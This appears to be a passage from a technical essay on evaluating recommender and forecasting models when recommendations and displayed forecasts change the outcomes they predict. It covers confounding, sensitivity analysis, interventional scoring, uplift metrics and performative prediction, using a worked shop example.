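Their own simulation illustrates this trade-off. It followed one user of an online platform for 751 rounds, in which each recommendation belonged to one of four topics. The user gave higher ratings to topics seen within the previous three rounds, so a correct analysis had to adjust for three past ratings. But four or five of the 26 or 27 combinations that the formula needed had no data, so it gave no estimate. Adjusting for just one past rating gave an estimated average rating of about 4.7 for one topic under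 a recommender that kept learning, close to the true value of 4.76. A slightly wrong model can therefore be more useful than a correct one that the data can't support, though outside a simulation the size of its error is unknown.

### Confounders that nobody recorded

If the records lack a confounder, methods that adjust for recorded confounders won't remove its influence. An analyst can't tell from the records whether a confounder is missing, but can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. As *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) explains, the analyst imagines a hidden confounder, varies how strongly it relates to the treatment and the outcome, and often reports the minimum strength that would reduce the effect to zero.

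Suppose the shop adjusts for customer type and estimates that a recommendation raises the chance of buying by 10 percentage points, but worries that customers who got the recommendation were more likely to have just received a bonus at work. If a bonus raises the chance of buying by the same amount with or without a recommendation, the bias is that amount times the difference in bonus rates between customers of the same type who did and did not get the recommendation. If a bonus raised the chance by 25 points and was 40 points more common among those who got the recommendation, it would explain the whole estimated effect (0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10). If it was only 4 points more common, it would explain 1 point, and the shop could ignore it.

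The calculation doesn't show which of these cases is true. Analysts often judge whether an unrecorded confounder is plausible by comparing it with the strongest recorded one, but this works only if the recorded confounders are a fair guide to the unrecorded ones. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) had only weak predictors of the specific outcome it studied, so it took its benchmark from a broader outcome, for which total device usage was the strongest confounder.

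Another approach is to assume a limit on how far the true propensities could be from the recorded ones. Suppose the recorded propensity for indifferent customers is 0.2, but individual values could lie between 0.1 and 0.4 depending on an unrecorded factor. Their 20 purchases after a recommendation could then stand for 50 to 200. Even if the figure for keen customers is exact, the forecast for recommending to everyone lies between 0.35 and 0.50.

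The Robust Deconfounder method uses such a bound to train recommenders that perform acceptably in the worst case. *PUID* (2026) criticises existing versions for applying one bound to all users and items. Hidden confounding is likely to be worse for a new customer with an almost empty profile than for one whose tastes the shop has recorded in detail, so a single bound will be too narrow for the first and too wide for the second.

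Some researchers have tried to recover the hidden confounder from the records. *The Deconfounded Recommender* builds on the deconfounder, a method by the statisticians Yixin Wang and David Blei. The method relies on having many treatments at once, such as recommendations of many products. If keenness influences all of them, the same customers tend to receive many related recommendations. The deconfounder fits a statistical model to this pattern and uses the factor it finds as a substitute for the hidden confounder.

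Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, reject the premise, arguing that a variable that accounts for the pattern among the treatments does not necessarily control for the confounding between treatments and outcome. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) is more favourable but raises the problem of overlap. Because the method calculates the substitute from the treatments, customers with the same value of the substitute may not differ enough in their treatments to allow a comparison.

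In their reply, *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), Wang and Blei maintained that the foundations of their work were intact, but listed the method's limitations. It assumes that no hidden confounder affects only one treatment, its estimates will have a higher variance, and they don't recommend it for treatments that influence one another, such as those in a time series. That last warning seems to apply to a recommender that learns from reactions to its earlier recommendations.

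The dispute narrowed in 2020. *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) gave a shorter explanation of why the method fails. Wang and Blei (2020) answered in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* that the counterexamples don't satisfy the required assumptions. In an update that April, the critics agreed that two assumptions Wang and Blei had newly proposed would be sufficient, but considered them additions to the original theory. A shop would still need to establish that its own data satisfy these assumptions, and a good fit to the pattern of recommendations doesn't establish that. In his *Comment* (2019), D'Amour doubts that the method can produce a single reliable estimate but thinks it could improve sensitivity analysis.

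### When to run an experiment

The shop should first work out which forecasts would change its decision. Suppose recommending the product is worthwhile if it raises the purchase rate by at least 2 points. If the adjusted estimate is 10 points and the strongest plausible confounder could account for 3, the remaining 7 points still justify the recommendation, and an experiment would add little. If the confounder could account for 9, the effect could be as small as 1 point, and the shop can't decide from its records.

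The shop should also run an experiment if the assistant used information that nobody stored, if some kinds of customers never received the recommendation, or if the recommendation is new. In these cases, more records of the same kind won't help. The shop can use the test that Gower-Winter and Krempl propose, or it can randomise a small share of its ordinary recommendations and log the propensities. With continued randomisation, the shop can also use the data for forecasts it hasn't thought of yet, provided that each recommendation whose effect it wants to forecast had some chance of appearing.

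## Scoring a forecast under intervention

Once the shop has a forecast, whether from its own model or from a supplier, it needs to measure how accurate that forecast will be when someone sets the recommendation. Let f(x, a) be the forecast for a customer with features x and recommendation a, and let ℓ be a loss function. The interventional accuracy of f is its expected loss when the shop sets the recommendation, averaged over customers and recommendations:

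R(f) = Σₐ w(a) · E[ ℓ(f(X, a), Y) | do(A=a) ]

Each expectation covers all customers. The weights w(a) add up to 1, and the evaluator has to choose and state them. Lower scores are better.

Ordinary test-set loss applies the same loss function to records that the analyst kept out of training:

L(f) = Σₐ P(A=a) · E[ ℓ(f(X, a), Y) | A=a ]

In the shop's records, the old assistant determines how much each recommendation counts toward the score and which customers are used to test its forecast. Of the customers used to test the forecast for A=1, 80% are keen, compared with half of all customers.

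### Choosing the weights

With equal weights, an error in the forecast for "recommended" counts as much as one in the forecast for "not recommended". This suits a shop that hasn't yet decided whether to recommend an item, because uplift depends equally on both forecasts.

The weights can also vary by customer to match a policy that the shop plans to use. Under "recommend to keen customers only", the score depends on just two of the four forecasts, 0.60 for keen customers with a recommendation and 0.10 for indifferent customers without one. The forecast for indifferent customers with a recommendation could be 0 or 0.90 without changing the score, so the score doesn't help the shop decide whether to extend the policy to them.

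If the weights follow the old policy, R(f) equals the test-set loss. That is the right score for the stock planner, who assumes the assistant won't change. If the policy in the weights depends on the forecast, the expected loss is the performative risk.

### How the ranking reverses

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with a purchase counted as 1 and no purchase as 0. If the forecast is p and customers buy at a rate of q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is the penalty for getting the rate wrong, and the first remains even when p = q.

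The observational forecasts match the recorded purchase rates of 0.52 and 0.18, and the two groups are equally large, so their expected Brier score is (0.2496 + 0.1476)/2 = 0.1986. The interventional forecasts of 0.40 and 0.30 each miss by 0.12, so their score is higher, and therefore worse, by 0.12² = 0.0144. If a coin toss decides the recommendation, the purchase rates become 0.40 and 0.30, and the observational forecasts score worse by 0.0144 instead.

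| Forecasts | Brier score on the shop's records | Brier score under random recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Observational: 0.52 with, 0.18 without | 0.1986 | 0.2394 |
| Interventional: 0.40 with, 0.30 without | 0.2130 | 0.2250 |
| By type and recommendation: 0.60, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.1730 | 0.1850 |

An analyst who chose between the first two rows by test-set loss would choose the wrong one. The two scores sometimes agree, as they do for the forecasts in the third row, which score best in both columns because they use the confounder as a feature. But an analyst can't tell from test-set loss alone whether the scores agree.

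Scores from different columns aren't comparable. The interventional forecasts are exactly right under random recommendation, but they score worse there than on the records because purchases are harder to predict when the purchase rate is closer to one half.

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, produced the same reversal in a simulation. They wanted to predict what outcomes would be if nobody received a treatment that about half the people were getting. They fitted one model to everybody and another to untreated people, weighted to represent the whole population. The first model had the lower mean squared error on the observed outcomes (2.9 against 5.5) but the higher error on outcomes without treatment (3.6 against 1.0).

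### Estimating the score from one outcome per customer

The score averages the loss separately for each recommendation, so it doesn't require knowing what the same customer would have done both with and without the recommendation. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same customer.

The simplest way to estimate it is a randomised holdout, in which the shop runs the coin-toss test on a random group of customers and keeps their records out of training. The shop needs about 490 customers in total to detect the 0.0144 difference between the first two rows of the table with 80% power.

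Old records can also work if the shop knows the propensities. Boyer and colleagues weight each loss by the inverse of the propensity, as the previous section did with purchases:

R̂ₐ(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{Aᵢ=a} ℓ(f(Xᵢ, a), Yᵢ) / eᵢ

Here eᵢ is customer i's propensity for recommendation a. For the observational forecast of 0.52, the squared errors add up to 98.56 among keen recipients and 26.24 among indifferent ones, so the estimate is (98.56/0.8 + 26.24/0.2)/1,000 = 0.2544. The same calculation for customers without a recommendation gives 0.2244. The average of the two, 0.2394, is the score under random recommendation. Boyer and colleagues show that the method works even if the forecasting model is wrong or leaves out some confounders, as long as the weights account for those confounders.

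Weighting makes the estimate noisier, so detecting the same difference takes about 860 of the shop's old records, compared with 490 randomised ones. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) stresses that the score is guaranteed to be unbiased only when the weights use the true propensities.

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) used film ratings to demonstrate the problem. Their partly synthetic dataset had a known rating for every user and film. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones, as happens when people rate films they like. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some films whose true rating was one, and another did so for an equal number whose true rating was four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. Averaging over only the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which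 made the worse predictions look better because few one-star ratings had been revealed. Weighting by the known propensities recovered the true errors.

Boyer and colleagues also applied their method to data from a US study of heart disease, building one model of risk under existing practice and another of risk without statins. On observed outcomes, the first model had a slightly lower squared error, 0.069 against 0.072. Under a hypothetical policy of no statins, the second model had the lower error by all three of their estimation methods, which put it at 0.085, 0.087 and 0.099. These estimates should agree if the models used to calculate them are right, so the ranking is more reliable than any single figure.

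### Calibration for each recommendation

A forecast is calibrated under intervention if, for every recommendation a and every forecast value p,

P(Y=1 | f(X, a)=p, do(A=a)) = p

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary calibration, which checks forecasts only for the treatment that each person actually received.

Suppose the shop forecasts a 0.35 chance of purchase for everyone, with or without a recommendation. In a randomised holdout, 35% of customers buy, so the forecast looks calibrated when the shop pools the two groups. But it is 5 points too low for customers who got the recommendation and 5 points too high for those who didn't.

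Checking the forecast for each recommendation against old records again requires weights. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, warn against comparing a forecast only with the outcomes of people who happened to receive the treatment. In the shop, this would mean comparing the correct forecast of 0.40 with a purchase rate of 0.52, which gives a ratio of observed to expected purchases of 1.3. With weighting, the ratio is 1. The observational forecast of 0.52 has a ratio of 1 without weighting and 0.77 with it. Keogh and van Geloven extend the method to treatments that continue over time, and advise estimating the propensities from the test data, since the policy in the test data may differ from the one in the training data.

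Even forecasts that pass this check can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the shop uses two models to forecast the probability that a customer buys. With the recommendation, the first model forecasts 0.40 for everyone. Without it, the second forecasts 0.50 for keen customers and 0.10 for indifferent ones. Each model is calibrated, but together they imply that the recommendation lowers the probability by 10 percentage points for keen customers and raises it by 30 for indifferent ones, when it actually raises both by 10. The average uplift is right, but the shop would withdraw the recommendation from keen customers and lose sales. The shop can avoid this by checking the calibration of both models within the same groups of customers.

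### Levels and uplift

A forecast's level accuracy is how close it comes to the purchase probabilities themselves, and its uplift accuracy is how close it comes to the difference between them. The interventional Brier score measures the first. For the second, let τ(x) be the true uplift for customers with features x and τ̂(x) the forecast one. The root mean squared error of uplift is

√E[ (τ̂(X) − τ(X))² ]

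The two measures rank the shop's forecasts quite differently:

| Forecasts | Brier score under random recommendation | Forecast uplift | Uplift error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By type and recommendation | 0.1850 | 0.10 | 0 |
| By type only: 0.58 and 0.12 | 0.1884 | 0 | 0.10 |
| By type only when not recommended | 0.2050 | −0.10 and +0.30 | 0.20 |
| By recommendation only: 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.2250 | 0.10 | 0 |

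The forecast that uses only customer type has nearly the best Brier score, but it implies that recommendations have no effect. Distinguishing keen customers from indifferent ones improves the score by 0.04, while knowing the effect of the recommendation improves it by only 0.0025 (a quarter of the squared uplift). A general measure of accuracy therefore mostly reflects how well a forecast identifies who buys.

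*Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (Reich, 2026) describes the same problem in research that uses predictions in place of measured outcomes. For example, a model might predict people's consumption from phone records because the records reveal who lives in a wealthy area. A cash transfer doesn't change where people live, so the model would predict that it has no effect. Reich measures the problem by dividing the average effect on predicted outcomes by the average effect on actual outcomes. In the shop, this ratio is 0 for the forecast by type only and 3.4 for the observational forecasts. When there is no experiment, Reich suggests checking whether a model predicts how each person changes over time, but presents this as a conjecture and tests it only on synthetic data.

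A ratio of averages can hide opposite errors, as in the third row of the table, where the ratio is 1. The shop can rank forecasts by their uplift error using a weighted outcome from *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (Sato, 2021). In a holdout assigned by coin toss, a purchase counts as +2 with the recommendation and −2 without it, and no purchase counts as 0. These values average to the uplift. Their mean squared distance from the forecast uplift equals the squared uplift error plus an amount that is the same for every forecast. The values are very noisy, so the shop would need about 4,400 customers to distinguish a forecast uplift of 0.10 from one of zero with 80% power.

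Marketers often use measures of ranking instead. They sort customers by forecast uplift and plot how many additional purchases the treatment produces as they move down the list. The Qini coefficient summarises this curve using purchase totals, and the area under the uplift curve (AUUC) uses average purchase rates. Neither changes if every forecast uplift rises by 20 points, although such a rise could change which customers a shop contacts.

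Li (2026), in *UpliftBench*, compared measures such as Qini and AUUC across 12 estimation methods. On 100 versions of a dataset with simulated outcomes, ranking the methods by Qini had a correlation of only 0.07 with ranking them by uplift error. The correlation for AUUC was 0.49 higher. This gap didn't appear in two other families of data with continuous outcomes, and Li couldn't explain why. *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases* (2026) also found Qini less stable than AUUC. Li also tested how well ranking measures work for choosing a method, using data from a job-training experiment. When the policy was to treat everyone with a positive forecast effect, choosing by any of three ranking measures was no better than choosing at random. This problem disappeared when a fixed budget limited treatment to the top 30%, because only the order matters in that case.

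For such a budget, a forecast of levels may be good enough. In an example from *The Amenability Framework* (2025), a model of conversion rates overestimated the effects but ranked people better than a model of the effects did, because people with higher conversion rates also responded more strongly. Ranking by level wouldn't help in the shop, where both types respond equally.

### Forecasts of changes to a simulated company

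*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tested whether language models can forecast the effects of changes to a business. Siddiqui and Perera built a simulator of bank call centres from one bank's 1999 records, checked it against later records from that bank and records from a second bank, and generated 14 fictional banks. Ten language models read each fictional bank's management reports and chose a plan. In a new conversation, each model then forecast the effects of the same list of changes, such as cutting two staff or introducing an AI voice agent.

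The simulator replays every change and the option of no change on the same 200 sequences of calls, so the difference between them is the effect. The models forecast the effect on five outcomes, including waiting time and staff cost, and gave an 80% prediction interval for each. With l and u as the ends of the interval and y as the simulated effect, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/β) · max(l − y, 0) + (2/β) · max(y − u, 0)

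where β = 0.2 is the share of effects that an 80% interval may miss. Lower is better. Suppose a change shortens calls by 8.6 seconds, so y = −8.6. An interval from −14 to −8 scores 6, its width. An interval from −14 to −10 is narrower but misses by 1.4 seconds, so it scores 4 + 10 × 1.4 = 18.

Nine models completed enough runs for a ranking, and their scores were 53 to 77% better than those of a baseline that always forecast exactly zero effect. That baseline is easy to beat, because its interval has no width and it pays the full penalty for any effect. On average, every model got the direction of each effect right, but all of them overstated three effects:

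| Change and outcome | Average forecasts | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for staff: shorter handling time | 9.0 to 12.6 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
| Callbacks: shorter waiting time | 1.1 to 5.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| AI voice agent: more repeat contacts | 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points | 0.10 percentage points |

The models overstated the effect on handling time by 5 to 47% and the increase in repeat contacts about fivefold. Siddiqui and Perera suggest that exaggerated vendor material in the test may have misled the models, but they haven't tested this. This explanation would account for the overstated benefits better than the overstated increase in repeat contacts, which is a drawback.

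A simulator can produce both outcomes for the same calls, which no real company can observe, but its effects may not be realistic. The call records include no calls with voice agents, so Siddiqui and Perera had to assume how one would change calls, using published ranges where they could find them. The models' fivefold error is therefore measured against these assumptions, and a real voice agent might cause more repeat contacts than the simulated one.

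Siddiqui and Perera also had 12 models forecast 33 real organisational changes, with names and dates disguised. Sixteen involved software teams adopting AI coding tools, 11 took place at call centres, and six came from randomised workplace trials. The models' ranking closely matched their ranking on the simulated banks, with a correlation of 0.92 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.92). Without the two changes at a US bank, the correlation fell to 0.73.

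This is evidence that the benchmark can identify better forecasters, but it doesn't confirm the simulated effect sizes. Outside the randomised trials, the "effect" was the difference between the periods before and after the change, which could have had other causes. The agreement may also partly reflect how accurate the models' uncertainty estimates were. Siddiqui works for Afterflow, which keeps the simulator and scoring code private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

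### Signs of a bad evaluation

An evaluator should first ask where the test data came from. A random split of old records can reveal overfitting but not confounding. Splitting the records by date doesn't help if the recommender followed the same rule throughout. The test data should come from randomised recommendations or be weighted using the recommendations' propensities.

A single score for all recommendations can hide a large error in a rare one. If 95% of the test customers got the recommendation and the other 5% got none, an error of 30 percentage points in the forecast for "none" adds only 0.05 × 0.30² = 0.0045 to the Brier score. The evaluation should report loss and calibration for each recommendation, along with the number of customers used to compute each figure.

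An evaluation without a "none" option can't measure uplift. Sato compared three recommenders on grocery data with simulated responses. The recommender whose recommended products had the highest purchase rate, 18.7%, raised that rate by only 3.0 percentage points. The one with the lowest rate, 13.6%, raised it by 5.1 points. In a similar test with films, one recommender made users less likely to watch the films it recommended, yet it had a higher viewing rate than another that made users more likely to watch its recommendations.

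## Forecasts that change the outcomes they are judged on

In most of the examples so far, the customer sees a recommendation but not the forecast behind it. Some systems also show the forecast, as when a streaming service puts "97% match" beside a film or a shopping assistant tells a customer, "You will love this." Such a forecast also serves as a recommendation, so it can help bring about the outcome it predicts. A forecast that customers never see can also affect the outcome if staff act on it, and a retrained model learns from sales that its earlier version influenced. Forecasts may therefore match outcomes because they were well founded or because they helped cause those outcomes.

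### Private and public predictions

Economists worried about forecasts changing outcomes long before recommender systems existed. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because an authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon, who wrote about elections, gave the formal reply in 1954 (described in the survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). An election forecast can draw voters to the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or to the one who is behind (an underdog effect).

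Grunberg and Modigliani called a prediction private if it has no influence on events and public if it can alter them. They asked when a public prediction can alter events and still come true. Let ŷ be the published prediction and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows from publishing it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The prediction comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ, which is where the graph of R meets the diagonal. The graph starts on or above the diagonal because R(0) can't be below 0, and ends on or below it because R(1) can't be above 1. If R is continuous, the graph must meet the diagonal at least once, so at least one public prediction would come true.

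In the match score example from the section on learning effects, consider customers who would buy with probability 0.2 if the displayed score were zero. Their purchase probability at a displayed score of ŷ is R(ŷ) = 0.2 + 0.5ŷ, so a score of 0.4 leads to a purchase probability of 0.4. The argument also covers predictions that make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a high score puts off customers who want something unusual. If their purchase probability were R(ŷ) = 0.6 − 0.5ŷ, a score of 0.4 would again be accurate.

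The proof shows only that such a prediction exists. A shop that doesn't know R still has to find that prediction, and may have no good reason to prefer it to other scores.

### A model and the data it produces

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning with a paper that is also called *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that arises once the model is in use. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution under an intervention that sets the parameters to θ. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it produces:

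PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z stands for one person's features and outcome. The model's parameters θ affect both the loss and the data, whereas in ordinary training the data stay the same whatever the model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest PR(θ) of all the models considered. A performatively stable model θₛ has a lower loss on D(θₛ) than any alternative, so retraining on data from D(θₛ) returns the same model.

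Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but their formulas also apply to two types of customer. Suppose keen customers would buy with probability 0.7 and indifferent ones with probability 0.3 if the model forecast 0.5 for everybody, and each 0.1 by which a forecast departs from 0.5 moves the purchase probability by 0.02 in the same direction. The stable model forecasts 0.75 and 0.25, and customers buy at those rates. The optimal model forecasts about 0.83 and 0.17, although customers then buy at rates of about 0.77 and 0.23. Its more extreme forecasts move the two purchase rates further apart, which makes purchases easier to predict and reduces the expected squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

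The framework assumes that a model θ produces the same distribution D(θ) whenever the shop deploys it. This assumption would fail if customers learned over time to ignore match scores.

A shop can check fairly easily whether its model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes, but this doesn't show whether the model is optimal. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking optimality requires comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data that alternative would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never contradict it.

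### Retraining a displayed score

The shop fits its first score before displaying any, so it starts at 0.2. After that, it displays the current score for a while, measures the purchase rate and uses that rate as the next score. With a very large number of customers in each round, this happens:

| Displayed score | Purchase rate | Gap | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.220 |
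| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.230 |
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.235 |
| 0.375 | 0.3875 | 0.0125 | 0.2375 |
| 0.40 (the limit) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.240 |

Retraining finds the score that comes true without anybody having to know R. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for this. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. In the shop it is 0.5, because raising the score by 10 points raises the purchase rate by 5.
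- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change. For squared error it is 2.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature the loss has as the model changes. For squared error this is also 2.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. In the shop, this factor is 0.5, and the distance halves each time. Every retraining shifts the data, which makes another retraining necessary, but under this condition each correction is smaller than the last.

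If customers reacted against the score by buying with probability 1 − ŷ, ε would be 1 and the condition would fail. Starting from 0.2, retraining would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although a score of 0.5 would come true. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions does not hold. In one example, the loss is a straight line, so the best fit is always at one end of the allowed range, and retraining jumps between the two ends even if the model's influence on the data is tiny.

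With a limited amount of data, retraining can only get close to the stable model, and the guarantee requires ε to be less than half of γ/β. The shop's ε is exactly half of γ/β, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, but retraining still works there. With 1,000 customers per round, the score would keep fluctuating around 0.4, typically within about 2 percentage points.

### What the lowest performative risk rewards

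In the table, the squared error rises as the gap between score and purchase rate closes. With q = 0.2 + 0.5ŷ as the purchase rate, the formula for the Brier score gives

q(1 − q) + (ŷ − q)² = 0.20 + 0.1ŷ

which is lowest at ŷ = 0. The performatively optimal score therefore tells these customers that there is no chance they will buy the product, when one in five does. Compared with a score of 0.4, it is badly calibrated and it halves sales, from 400 to 200 per thousand customers. It wins because infrequent purchases are easier to predict. The unavoidable part of the error, q(1 − q), falls from 0.24 to 0.16, while the penalty for being wrong by 20 points is only 0.04.

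Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into the model's loss on the present data and the change in that loss when the model's use alters the data. On the data that a score of 0.4 produces, a score of zero would have a squared error of 0.40, compared with the present 0.24. Displaying zero then discourages customers until the error falls to 0.20. The improvement from 0.24 to 0.20 comes entirely from changing the customers, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

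Minimising performative risk can also give nearly identical customers opposite scores. For a customer who would buy with probability x at a score of zero, the expected squared error at a score of ŷ is x + (0.5 − 2x)ŷ. The best score is therefore 0 if x is below 0.25 and 1 if x is above it. Two customers with x = 0.24 and x = 0.26 have stable scores of 0.48 and 0.52. If performative risk were minimised, the first would see a 0% match and the second a 100% match, and they would buy with probabilities of 0.24 and 0.76. The expected squared error for each would fall only from 0.2496 to 0.24.

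Performative risk with a squared loss measures how predictable customers become. Neither a shop nor its customers want predictability for its own sake. If the shop put sales into the loss function instead, it would be choosing a persuasive message, and the number it displayed would no longer be a forecast.

The conflict is small when forecasts have little influence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the shop, this limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee. If the score's influence were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the limit would be 0.05, and the stable and optimal scores would be 0.21 and 0.19.

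*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that the stable and optimal scores can be far apart when influence is strong. It identifies conditions under which performative risk is convex, so that a search that always moves downhill will find the optimum. A convex loss function doesn't guarantee that performative risk is convex. With an influence of 0.6, the shop's expected squared error would be 0.2 + 0.2ŷ − 0.2ŷ², which is lowest at scores of 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5. Retraining would converge to 0.5, the only score that comes true, even though it has the highest performative risk.

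### Alarms with a cut-off

Continuity is a natural assumption when the customer reads the score, because 0.41 and 0.42 look much alike. It often fails when staff read the score, because they tend to act only if it passes a cut-off. If the retention desk in the churn example offers restless subscribers the discount only when the forecast exceeds 0.5, they leave at a rate of 0.70 for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0.30 for higher ones. No forecast then equals the rate it leads to, so R never meets the diagonal.

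Boeken and colleagues use three rounds of simulated data to show that retraining an alarm like this can make it useless. Each simulated person has a feature between 0 and 1, and the risk of the bad outcome rises with that feature.

1. The system is off, and about half of the people have the bad outcome.
2. The system uses a model trained on the first round. Staff act on everyone whose forecast exceeds one half, which removes that person's risk entirely. The share of bad outcomes falls to about 1 in 33.
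3. The system uses a model retrained on the second round. In those data, the people most at risk had no bad outcomes, so the new model gives them a low forecast, nobody acts, and the share returns to about one half.

The figures are from Boeken and colleagues. Their printed formula for the example gives about 0.22 in the second round instead of 1/33, but leads to the same rise and fall.

In the shop, 180 subscribers would leave in the month without an alarm and 100 in the first month with it. Retraining would then remove the alarm, and the number would return to 180. The next retraining would restore the alarm, and the one after that would remove it again. An analyst who looked only at how well each model fit the latest month's records would approve every model.

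The desk needs the baseline predictor, which stays at 0.70. But once every restless subscriber gets a discount, the new records lack overlap, because they include no restless subscribers who went without one. Boeken and colleagues prove that data from a system in use don't determine the baseline predictor without randomisation or further assumptions. The shop can use the records from before the alarm, if subscribers haven't changed since, or withhold the discount from a small random share of restless subscribers.

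### A calibrated forecast always exists

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can achieve a form of calibration even when responses jump, but only if the forecasts are partly random. In the churn example, a model could forecast 0.49 for half of the restless subscribers, chosen at random, and 0.51 for the rest. The desk ignores the first group, who leave at a rate of 0.70, and gives the discount to the second, who leave at 0.30. The average forecast is 0.50, and half of these subscribers leave.

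Perdomo's requirement is stricter than a match on average. Let p be the forecast and c(x, p) a test, which is a function that assigns a weight to each combination of features and forecast. For every test in a chosen collection,

| E[ c(x, p) · (y − p) ] | ≤ δ

where δ is a small tolerance. A test that gives everyone a weight of 1 checks the overall average, and a test that gives a weight of 1 to keen customers and 0 to others checks the average among keen customers. Forecasters can find predictions that satisfy this without knowing how people respond. One suitable procedure runs as follows:

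1. Before each forecast, consider every value that it could take. For each value, add up the past misses (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases with similar features and similar forecasts.
2. Choose the value at which the sum is zero, so that past misses in both directions cancel. If the sum is positive even at 1, forecast 1, and if it is negative even at 0, forecast 0.
3. Issue the forecast, observe the outcome and repeat.
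4. After n rounds, each of which has produced a forecasting rule, pick one of those n rules at random for each new person.

The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in problems where forecasts have no influence. The proof assumes that outcomes are bounded, that the forecast doesn't change the features, and that outcomes respond to forecasts in the same way over time. The response doesn't have to be continuous. To this extent, Morgenstern was too pessimistic.

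Perdomo also proves that, for binary outcomes and squared loss, forecasts that pass suitable tests are performatively stable. But they can be as bad as any stable model. In the paper's example, the outcome has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A random mixture of one half and a slightly higher value passes every test whose weight varies continuously with the forecast, yet its squared error is about 0.25. Always forecasting 0 would give an error of 0.01, as would always forecasting 1.

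The proviso about continuous tests matters in the shop because an auditor who separated forecasts of 0.49 from forecasts of 0.51 would soon notice that 70% of the first group left and only 30% of the second. More importantly, the shop loses 40 more subscribers with the random forecasts. Of the 200 restless subscribers, 100 leave under the calibrated mixture, while only 60 leave when the alarm forecasts 0.70 for all of them and the desk's intervention makes that forecast wrong.

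### The case against forecasts that come true

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue that such forecasts are the wrong goal when the purpose is to decide who gets help. Their main example is a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, in which a model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. The prediction was accurate because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care. But if doctors used the model to admit only high-risk patients, they would send asthmatics home, where many more would die.

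Zezulka and Genin then imagine a forecaster whose only aim is to be right. A forecast of low risk for asthmatics turns out wrong because doctors send them home and they get worse, and a forecast of high risk turns out wrong because doctors treat them and they recover. Only a forecast of middling risk comes true, because it leaves doctors unsure how to treat asthmatics, and the results are middling. But asthmatics then do worse than they would have with intensive care. The random churn forecasts have the same fault.

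They call this strategy endogenization, because the forecaster accounts for the forecast's own influence on the outcome. They object that it treats a forecast as a prediction of what will happen, when doctors had asked for help deciding what to do. If asthmatics died after the model had classified them as low-risk, the hospital would at least notice that something was wrong. When a harmful forecast fulfils itself, as with the radiotherapy model of van Amsterdam and colleagues, the outcomes match the forecast and don't reveal the problem. Endogenization provides no way to recognise such a forecast.

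In their second example, an employment service predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time, and caseworkers use the prediction to fill a limited number of training places. Some caseworkers think that training is wasted on people at high risk. If this view prevails, those people get no training and stay unemployed, as predicted. In earlier work on Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers were less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most.

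Several other schools of thought accept that accuracy isn't enough. The philosophers Richard Rudner, Carl Hempel and Heather Douglas argued that scientists should weigh the practical consequences of being wrong, so a modeller might prefer to overestimate the risk for asthmatics. Zezulka and Genin reply that this protects only against errors, and a self-fulfilling forecast isn't an error. The effect of an error may also depend on a policy that nobody has settled yet. Overestimating a jobseeker's risk does harm if caseworkers neglect high-risk people, but helps if caseworkers prioritise them.

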